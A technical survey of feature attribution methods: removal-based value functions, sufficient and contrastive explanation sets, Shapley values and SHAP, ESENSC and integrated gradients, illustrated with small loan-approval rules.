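# Axioms for Feature Attribution and the Formal Meaning of Sufficiency in Explanation

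## Background: attribution, axioms, sufficiency and necessity

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its contribution to that prediction. The inputs, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the answers on a loan form. If a bank's model rejects an application, an attribution method might assign −0.4 to the applicant's debt and +0.1 to her savings.

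Other explanations name a set of features without scoring them and make a claim about the set as a whole, for instance that income and savings are enough for approval whatever the other answers are. Researchers have tried to make both kinds of explanation exact. They state axioms for scores, which are properties that any acceptable scoring method must have, and they define what "enough" means for sets in terms of logic, probability or causes. Mechanistic explanations instead describe the computation inside the model that leads from the inputs to the output.

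### Two lending rules

Two rules that anyone can check by hand make the definitions easier to compare. The loan rule approves an applicant who has an income and also has savings or a guarantor (someone who undertakes to repay the loan if the borrower cannot). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

$$f(\text{income}, \text{savings}, \text{guarantor}) = \text{income} \land (\text{savings} \lor \text{guarantor}).$$

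The applicant has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1, approval.

The debt rule approves an applicant who has no debt or who has a guarantor:

$$g(\text{debt}, \text{guarantor}) = \lnot\,\text{debt} \lor \text{guarantor}.$$

This applicant has a debt and a guarantor, so the input is (1, 1), and the output is again 1. A real credit model would learn its rule from data and have many more inputs, but the definitions apply to these simple models too, because they are also functions that turn features into a decision.

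### Scores and baselines

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a model $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$ as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$ relative to $x'$. They justify the baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, perhaps without noticing, with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents that absence. They use an all-black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects in pictures.

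Changing the baseline can completely change the scores, even if the model and input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which is "and" for yes/no features, at the input (1, 1). They use integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes. Both sets of scores are correct relative to their baselines.

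For the loan rule, an obvious baseline is the applicant with none of the three assets, (0, 0, 0), whom the rule rejects. The all-zero baseline works less well for the debt rule, which approves an applicant with no debt and no guarantor. The prediction and the baseline prediction are then equal, so the scores must sum to zero, though individual scores can be nonzero.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

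Many attribution methods depend on what a model would output if some features were missing, but a model with three inputs will not run on two. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that instead simulate removing features, and lists more than a dozen ways of doing so.

A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ count as known. It must return the ordinary prediction when every feature is known, and the values of the missing features must not affect it. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring part of a picture fails the second requirement, because a blurred mountain is still recognizable as a mountain.

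*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) works with three conventions, and they are also the three that Sarpong and Commey call canonical. Write $x_S$ for the known part of the input and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. The simplest convention sets each missing feature to its baseline value:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Another draws the missing values at random from the population, independently of what is known about this applicant, and averages the outputs:

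$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S;\, X_{\bar S})\,].$$

The last draws them only from people who match the applicant on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

Suppose that half of all loan applicants have an income, that everyone with an income has savings and nobody else does, and that half have a guarantor, regardless of income. For the applicant who has all three, the loan rule then gives these values:

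| Known features | Missing ones set to 0 | Drawn independently | Drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| savings | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| guarantor | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings, guarantor | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| income, savings | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the rule rejects an applicant with an income when savings and guarantor are set to 0. If savings and guarantor are two independent coin flips, at least one of them is 1 three-quarters of the time. If we draw only from people with an income, all of them have savings and the rule approves every one. The rule never approves an applicant with savings alone, but the conditional value in the savings row is 1 because everyone in this population with savings also has an income.

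The independent draw is also odd, because it creates applicants who do not exist, with an income and no savings. The two averages are equal when the features are independent. Otherwise, the conditional average is harder to compute because it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

### What an axiom does

An axiom in this field is a property that a method must have for every model and every input within its scope. When an attribution looks wrong, the model may be behaving strangely, the method may be at fault, or the altered inputs used to test it may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that told these cases apart.

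An axiom rules out any attribution method that violates it, even in a single case. One half of the sensitivity axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and their predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. (The other half requires a score of zero for a feature that the model does not use.) The obvious method of scoring a feature by the gradient, the slope of the output at the input, violates the first half. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-input network whose output rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays flat at 1 from there on. Between the baseline $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient gives the only feature a score of zero.

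Completeness is a stronger demand. It requires the scores to add up to the change in the prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This rules out another natural method, scoring each feature by how far the output falls when that feature alone is reset to its baseline value. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), resetting either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore scores 1, and the scores sum to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline.

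Satisfying an axiom is weak evidence for a method, since many others may satisfy it too. Singling one out requires a characterisation theorem, which states that exactly one method in a given class satisfies a given list of axioms. For the function $x_1 x_2$, completeness requires the two scores to sum to 1. If features with interchangeable roles and equal values must also get equal scores, each score must be 1/2. A characterisation theorem establishes this kind of uniqueness for all the models in its scope, and the best known one leads to Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff that comes from game theory. The uniqueness always depends on what the theorem assumes. The Shapley axioms, for example, apply once somebody has chosen a value function, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the axioms leave this choice open.

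### Attribution and mechanism

Some axioms also determine what an attribution describes. Implementation invariance, another requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues, is that any two networks that compute the same function must receive identical scores, however different they are inside. For example, a bank could program the loan rule above as written, or it could check "income and savings", then "income and guarantor", and approve if either check succeeds. Both programs make the same decision for every applicant, so an invariant method assigns the same scores in both cases.

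Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must deal with the model's internals, such as individual neurons or intermediate representations, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by switching a component off. They describe input attribution as identifying which inputs matter but leaving out the computations that link inputs to outputs. Mechanistic work usually produces a circuit, a part of the network that researchers propose as responsible for some behaviour.

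*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature attribution alongside component attribution, which scores the internal parts of a model. Methods of both kinds perturb something and observe the output, use gradients, or fit a simple linear model. Nearly the same arithmetic can therefore produce a score for a pixel or a neuron, even though the first score is about the input and the second is about the model's internals.

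### Sufficient and contrastive sets

In elementary logic, $A$ is sufficient for $B$ if $A$ implies $B$, and necessary for $B$ if $B$ implies $A$. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) trace the two notions from logic to probability and causality in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, and show that there they differ in ways that logic does not allow. The logical versions are the easiest to state for a model, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) state them in symbols in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

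A set $S$ of features is a sufficient set for the prediction $f(x)$ if the prediction stays the same whenever the features in $S$ keep their values, whatever the others do:

$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Here $z$ ranges over all possible inputs, including ones that never occur in practice. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It need not be the smallest sufficient set. For example, suppose a rule approves anyone who has a state guarantee, or who has both an income and savings. An applicant with all three has two minimal sufficient reasons, the state guarantee alone and the income and savings together.

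A contrastive set is a set of features whose change alone can alter the prediction:

$$\exists z:\quad f(z_S;\, x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x).$$

Here "can" means that some change to the features in $S$ must alter the decision, but not every change has to. If savings were a sum of money, emptying the account would alter the decision, but a small withdrawal might not.

An indispensable feature is one that belongs to every sufficient set:

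$$i \in \bigcap\,\{\,S : S \text{ is sufficient for } f(x)\,\}.$$

With three yes/no features there are only eight sets to try, and the loan rule gives the following for the applicant who has everything:

| Set | Sufficient? | Contrastive? |
|---|---|---|
| no features | no | no |
| income | no | yes |
| savings | no | no |
| guarantor | no | no |
| income, savings | yes | yes |
| income, guarantor | yes | yes |
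| savings, guarantor | no | yes |
| all three | yes | yes |

The minimal sufficient reasons are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. Income is in both, so it is necessary for approval. The smallest changes that can turn approval into rejection are losing income alone or losing both savings and the guarantor. Savings belong to a minimal sufficient reason because income alone does not guarantee approval. But they are not necessary, since an applicant who loses only her savings is still approved because she has a guarantor.

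The two columns of the table are linked. A set of features is sufficient exactly when no change to the remaining features can alter the prediction, which means the remaining features do not form a contrastive set. A duality theorem uses this link to relate minimal sufficient sets to minimal contrastive sets.

The literature uses several names for these notions. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) calls a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation and treats it as the answer to the question "Why?" *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, also records the names "prime implicant" and "sufficient reason" for it, though "sufficient reason" can also mean a sufficient set that is not minimal. The term "necessary" is more confusing, because it can describe either a single feature or a set of features. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in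 *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature necessary if it appears in every minimal sufficient reason, which makes it indispensable in the sense above. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a necessary reason is a minimal contrastive set. Under the loan rule, savings and guarantor together form a necessary reason, but neither is a necessary feature.

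A prediction may have no indispensable feature. Huang and colleagues give a rule with four yes/no features that outputs 1 when at least two of the first three are 1. If all four are 1, any two of the first three form a minimal sufficient reason, and no feature is in all three pairs. The fourth feature is in none of them because the rule never uses it.

In the debt rule, debt is also in no minimal sufficient reason, but the cause is different. For the applicant with a debt and a guarantor, {guarantor} is the only minimal sufficient reason. Losing the guarantor would lead to rejection, whereas clearing the debt would change nothing. The rule still uses debt, because debt alone determines the decision for an applicant without a guarantor. This dependence shows in the value function. With missing features set to 0, the output is 1 when nothing is known, 0 when only the debt is known, and 1 when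 both the debt and the guarantor are known.

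## Shapley values: deriving scores from fair-division axioms

The value function of the loan rule has eight values, one for each set of features that might be known. An attribution has to turn them into three scores, one per feature. Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this form in 1953. He worked out how a group of players should divide their joint earnings, given the amount $v(S)$ that each subgroup $S$ could earn without the others. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the amount to be divided is the difference between the prediction and the model's output when no feature is known.

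### Four axioms and one formula

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $\phi_i(v)$ the score of feature $i$. Shapley's axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every set $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every set $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
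- Linearity: $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$ for all value functions $v$, $w$ and numbers $a$, $b$.

Shapley's theorem, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) restates for games played by features, is that exactly one scoring rule satisfies all four:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

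The formula gives each feature the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over all $n!$ orders of revealing the features one at a time. For the loan rule with missing features set to 0, the output changes from 0 to 1 once in each of the six orders. Income causes the change in the four orders where it does not come first, so it scores 2/3. Savings cause it only in the order income, savings, guarantor, and the guarantor only in the order income, guarantor, savings, so each scores 1/6.

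Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give reasons for such properties in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Completeness is part of the problem, since the point is to share out the whole difference. A feature the model never reads should get nothing, and they regard symmetry as obvious. They argue for linearity because a list of scores already forces a linear summary on the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model has. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so one would expect its scores to be the averages of the trees' scores.

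If these reasons are good, the theorem is a strong argument for Shapley values. No measurement can settle whether savings should get 1/6 or 1/4. Axioms are easier to judge than scores, and anyone who prefers 1/4 must say which of the four axioms they reject. The formula also needs only the model's outputs, so it works for every kind of model and satisfies implementation invariance.

### The uniqueness proof

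The proof breaks a complicated value function into simple ones whose scores are beyond dispute. The simple ones are unanimity games, which pay 1 when all the members of a given set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise:

$$u_T(S) = 1 \text{ if } T \subseteq S, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a game's payoff is $c$ instead of 1. Features outside $T$ never change the payoff, so their scores are zero by the null player axiom. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so their scores are equal by symmetry. By completeness, these equal scores add up to $c$, so each is $c/|T|$.

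Every value function is a constant plus a sum of such games, in exactly one way:

$$v = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} c_T\,u_T, \qquad c_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

The number $c_T$, which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend, is what the features in $T$ add together beyond the contributions of all the smaller sets inside $T$. Linearity lets us add up the scores from the separate games, and the constant contributes nothing because every feature is a null player in it. Therefore

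$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

This shows that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. Averaging each feature's changes over all orders gives a rule that does. In any single order, the changes add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ and a null player never causes a change. Averaging over all orders treats interchangeable features alike, and the average is linear in $v$.

With missing features set to 0, the loan rule pays 1 to any set that contains income and savings or income and guarantor. Adding the two unanimity games counts the full set twice, so one copy has to come off:

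$$v = u_{\{1,2\}} + u_{\{1,3\}} - u_{\{1,2,3\}},$$

where 1 is income, 2 is savings and 3 is guarantor. The scores follow by equal division within each game.

| Part of $v$ | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $u_{\{1,3\}}$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $-u_{\{1,2,3\}}$ | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

We can also treat each missing feature as an independent fair coin flip instead of a 0. With nothing known, the rule approves 3/8 of the time, and the values for a single known feature are the 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 found earlier. The same formula then gives income a score of 11/24 and the other two features 1/12 each. These scores add up to 5/8, the difference between 3/8 and the value of 1 for approval. Income's score is four times that of savings in the first calculation and five and a half times in the second.

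Both results satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms give no basis for preferring one over the other. Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in attributions of this type.

### SHAP

Shapley values are best known in machine learning under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a small model of its own,

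$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They show that six earlier methods produce explanations of this form. One is LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the input.

Lundberg and Lee require three properties. Local accuracy requires $g$ to match the prediction when all features are present, which amounts to completeness. Missingness requires a score of zero for features absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score in the first model is at least as high as in the second. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method of this additive form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

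As stated, the theorem is wrong. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, whose axioms include symmetry, and claim that symmetry is redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. For the loan rule with an all-zero baseline, the order income, savings, guarantor gives the scores 0, 1 and 0. This method has all three properties, but it gives savings and guarantor different scores even though they play the same role. Adding symmetry back to the list repairs the theorem.

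Lundberg and Lee's practical contribution is Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating the scores. It evaluates the model with various sets of features present and fits the line $g$ to the outputs by weighted least squares, with weights chosen so that the best-fitting slopes are the Shapley values. With three features, all sets of one or two features have equal weight, and the line must pass exactly through the values for no features and for all three. For the loan rule with an all-zero baseline, the fitted slopes are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

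Sundararajan and Najmi list several other versions of the Shapley value in the literature, which differ in how they use the model, the training data and a baseline. In their view, this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any one version. Deep SHAP, one of the variants, applies the Shapley formula layer by layer, so its scores depend on how the model is implemented. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with an all-zero baseline, it gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first.

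They also give their own uniqueness theorem, with axioms stated in terms of the model $f$ instead of the value function. They keep versions of the four standard axioms and add two more. Changing a feature's units must not change its score, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Under some technical conditions, the only method that satisfies all six is Baseline Shapley, which sets missing features to their baseline values. Replacing the last axiom with a different one singles out integrated gradients instead. The theorem covers more of the procedure than Shapley's does, but it assumes a single baseline, which somebody still has to choose.

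### Independent or conditional removal

The sharpest disagreement is about averages over a population. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional removal but approximate it by independent removal, which is easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this definition is mistaken and that independent removal is the correct method.

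Their example is a model that uses only one of two features that always agree. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with savings, and ignores whether they have a guarantor. Half of all applicants have savings, and the same half have a guarantor. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the output for an applicant with both is 1/2 above the average, and this difference is divided between the two features.

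| | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Savings known | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantor known | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of savings | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of guarantor | 0 | 1/4 |

Conditional removal gives half the credit to the guarantor feature, which the model does not use. This is consistent with the null player axiom, which is about $v$. Under conditional removal, $v$ depends on the guarantor because learning that an applicant has one reveals that she also has savings. However, conditional removal violates the corresponding axiom about $f$, the half of the sensitivity axiom that gives unused features a score of zero.

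Janzing and colleagues justify independent removal by causal reasoning. They treat the program's inputs as causes of its output and ask what happens when someone sets a few of them by hand. Setting the guarantor input to 1 in the bank's software does not change anyone's savings, so the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and averaging over that distribution gives the independent average. The argument requires no knowledge of how savings and guarantors are related in the world, because it concerns only the program.

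Conditional removal can also make the opposite error. In the earlier population, income and savings always go together. For the applicant with all three features, conditional removal under the loan rule gives income and savings 1/4 each and the guarantor zero, although the rule uses the guarantor. No applicant in that population has an income but no savings, so a guarantor never changes the decision.

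Sundararajan and Najmi find a similar problem in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model uses three of ten features, but conditional removal gives non-zero scores to the other seven. With exact matching, if every value in a patient's record is unique, any one feature identifies that patient, so the first feature in an order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives the ten features equal scores, regardless of the model.

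Independent removal also causes problems by creating impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. If the first two are fixed and the third is drawn independently, the third will almost never be their product. The model learned nothing about such inputs in training, but its outputs on them still influence the scores. The paper also cites an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against a protected group on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, which makes the explanations look fair.

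Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each kind of removal is right for a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so her explanation should be true to the model and use independent removal. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success uses a model only to learn about the patients, so she needs scores that are true to the data. Conditional removal provides these by sharing credit among correlated genes.

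They tested both claims. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending site, and replaced each applicant's features with the population average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the scores came from independent removal. This result was close to inevitable, because the test measures the same quantity that independent removal computes. In a linear model, a feature's score under independent removal is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is also how far the log odds of default fall when the feature moves to the average.

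The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes than independent removal did. They also found that elastic net regression spreads credit among correlated genes by itself, so a biologist could keep independent removal and change the model instead.

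Chen and colleagues conclude that a zero score for unused features is not a good axiom for every purpose. That seems right, but it means that the choice of scores now depends on the purpose of the explanation, when Shapley's axioms were supposed to settle it. For explaining how a given rule reaches its decision, as in this report's examples, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. The unrealistic inputs in their approach are still a drawback, and a large one when the features depend heavily on each other.

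Under conditional removal, the scores also depend on which features count as players. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one column is an exact copy of another. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have both an income and savings, and each is an independent fair coin flip. For an approved applicant, each feature scores 3/8. If the bank records savings in two identical columns, income scores 5/12 and each savings column scores 1/6. The total for savings falls from 3/8 to 1/3, although the decisions are the same for every applicant. If one column held a protected characteristic and the other a harmless-looking proxy for it, two auditors could report different numbers for the same model depending on which columns they included.

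One remedy is to use causal knowledge about the features. Frye and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that merely copies another gets zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps symmetry and builds the value function from interventions on the features, so the scores also count effects that pass through other features. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about these causes.

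### Are linearity and completeness justified?

Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms themselves. They note that if symmetry, null player or linearity is dropped, some other way of dividing the total satisfies the remaining two. Singling out the Shapley formula therefore requires all three, so a weak reason for any one of them weakens the case for the formula.

Linearity seems the most technical of the four axioms. In game theory, it means that the winnings from two games add up to the winnings from their sum. It is less clear why sums of models matter to someone who wants to understand one loan decision, though the random forest gives one reason. Linearity can also be replaced with a condition called marginality, since Young proved that Shapley values are the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and marginality. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) explains that,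 for features, marginality means that a feature that makes the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same score in both. This is easier to defend than linearity because it requires only that a feature's score depend on what that feature does.

Completeness is harder to replace, since it also appears in Young's list. Without it, the Banzhaf value qualifies, among others. It averages a feature's contributions over all sets of other features with equal weight. For the loan rule with an all-zero baseline, it gives scores of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which satisfy the other three axioms but add up to 5/4 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

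*Feature Importance* (2023) objects that when features interact, there is no reason to expect their importance to be additive. The paper is about importance across a whole dataset, but the objection applies equally to a single prediction. Compare the loan rule with a points system that awards 2/3 of a point for an income, 1/6 for savings and 1/6 for a guarantor. For an applicant who has all three, both models output 1, and from an all-zero baseline both get the Shapley scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If she loses her income, the loan rule drops to 0 but the points system drops only to 1/3. If she loses her savings, the loan rule does not change, while the points system drops by 1/6. A model in which savings and guarantor are substitutes can therefore get the same scores as one in which they add up, because dividing each dividend $c_T$ equally erases the information about which features acted together.

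Defenders can answer, as Sundararajan and Najmi do, that completeness defines the task. Someone who wants a breakdown of the prediction needs parts that add up to it, and must accept that a breakdown is a summary. This is a fair answer, but it justifies Shapley values only for people who want a breakdown. The same applies to another complaint in *Feature Importance*, that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It means that the output changes by 7.2 on average when the feature is added in a random order, but few people with a question about a loan are asking about random orders. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the complaint and adds that the scores correspond to no tangible property, such as a share of explained variance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) develops a separate objection from logicians,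 that a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient reason can score higher than one that does.

### ESENSC: other axioms and a cheaper score

Calculating Shapley values exactly from the formula takes $2^n$ values of $v$, more than a million for 20 features, so practitioners usually settle for estimates. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, change the axioms instead, and obtain a score that they can compute exactly from $2n + 2$ values, or 42 for 20 features. It uses only the sets with no features, one feature, all but one, and all of them. The score starts from the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last:

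$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr].$$

These numbers need not add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The method divides the remainder, which can be negative, equally among the features that change the output in at least one of those two positions. All other features get zero.

The first two axioms are still completeness and the null player axiom. The third applies to value functions with no dividends for sets of three or more features, and requires each pair to split its joint dividend equally. Roughly, the fourth requires the gap between two features' scores to depend only on the gap between their contributions, provided that the features sharing the remainder stay the same. The fifth, information parsimony, allows at most $2n + 2$ values of $v$ to affect the scores. For four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies all five. Shapley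 values satisfy the first four, so only the fifth axiom, a limit on computation, separates the two methods. Hiraki and colleagues describe this limit as a budget for information, and it is not derived from what makes an explanation correct.

The loan rule shows what the saving can cost. With an all-zero baseline, no feature achieves anything alone, and only income makes a difference when it comes last. ESENSC therefore gives income 1 and the other two zero. Savings matter only when income is present and the guarantor is absent, and the method never compares the two sets that would reveal this. With coin flips, all three features change the output when they come first, and ESENSC gives 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, the same as the Shapley formula. (With three features the budget of eight values covers every set, so here both methods satisfy all five axioms.)

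Hiraki and colleagues construct a four-feature value function in which adding any feature never lowers the output, yet ESENSC gives one feature a score of −0.05. That feature's Shapley value is 0.075.

Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. ESENSC stayed close to the exact Shapley values on California house prices and credit data, with neural networks and tree-based models, and generally came closer than the usual sampling estimates. These comparisons stop at 16 features because the exact values took too long to compute beyond that. The tests with up to 512 features measured only running time.

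## Integrated gradients: deriving scores from axioms about paths

The Shapley formula treats each feature as either known or missing. That suits a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant has a guarantor. But many features are quantities, and a model's output may change gradually as, for example, savings rise from 0 to 10,000. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for neural networks, moves all the features together from their baseline values to their actual values and credits each feature with the part of the output's change that its movement causes.

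### The formula

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

The point $x' + t(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$. The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ alone. The integral averages that slope along the line, and multiplying the average by the change in the feature gives the feature's share of the output's change. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points on the line are enough to approximate the integral in practice. By comparison, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in a single Shapley order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

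Yes/no rules have no slopes, so we first have to extend the loan rule to numbers between 0 and 1. One extension is

$$x_1(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3),$$

where 1 is income, 2 is savings and 3 is guarantor. This is the probability of approval if the applicant has each asset independently with probability $x_i$. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three features equal $t$. The slope in income is $2t - t^2$, which averages 2/3, and the slope in savings is $t(1 - t)$, which averages 1/6. These are the Shapley scores for an all-zero baseline. The two methods agree for any yes/no rule extended in this way, because both divide a product of features equally among its factors.

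Another extension is $x_1\min(1, x_2 + x_3)$. The slope in income is now $2t$ up to the halfway point and 1 after it, which averages 3/4. The slope in savings is $t$ up to the halfway point and 0 after it, which averages 1/8. More extreme extensions are also possible:

| Extension of the loan rule | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| $x_1\min(1, x_2 + x_3)$ | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
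| $x_1^{10}(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)$ | 65/66 | 1/132 | 1/132 |
| $x_1(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)^{10}$ | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

All four formulas make the same decision for every possible applicant. In the last row, savings score higher than income, although nobody without an income can get the loan. Implementation invariance permits this because the four formulas are different functions once we allow values between 0 and 1. But every applicant's inputs are either 0 or 1, so the differences between the rows come entirely from inputs that the bank will never see. The outputs of a neural network trained on yes/no answers can differ in the same way, because its training data don't directly constrain them at values between 0 and 1.

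For yes/no features, this is a good reason to prefer Baseline Shapley, which never uses the in-between values. For amounts of money, those values describe possible applicants, and ignoring them loses information. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley gives each number 1/2 because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

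### The axioms behind it

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because adding up each feature's slope times its movement, over all features and along the whole line, gives the total change in the output. Linearity holds because the slope of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their slopes. Implementation invariance holds because two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes. An unused feature has a slope of zero everywhere, so it scores zero. This property is half of the sensitivity axiom and is also called the dummy axiom.

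Symmetry preservation requires equal scores for interchangeable features whose values are equal in both the input and the baseline. Such features stay equal along the straight line, so the model's slopes with respect to them are equal too.

Sundararajan and colleagues use completeness to derive the other half of the sensitivity axiom, which concerns a feature that changes the prediction on its own. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness does not guarantee this property for every method. For example, a method that always assigns the whole change in prediction to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature zero even when only the second feature changed. Integrated gradients avoids this because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every unchanged feature, so if only one feature changed, that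 feature must receive the whole change in prediction.

Completeness requires a condition on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues assume a continuous function that has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients would give its only feature a score of 0, although the output rises by 1. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, provided that the slopes exist at almost every point of the path.

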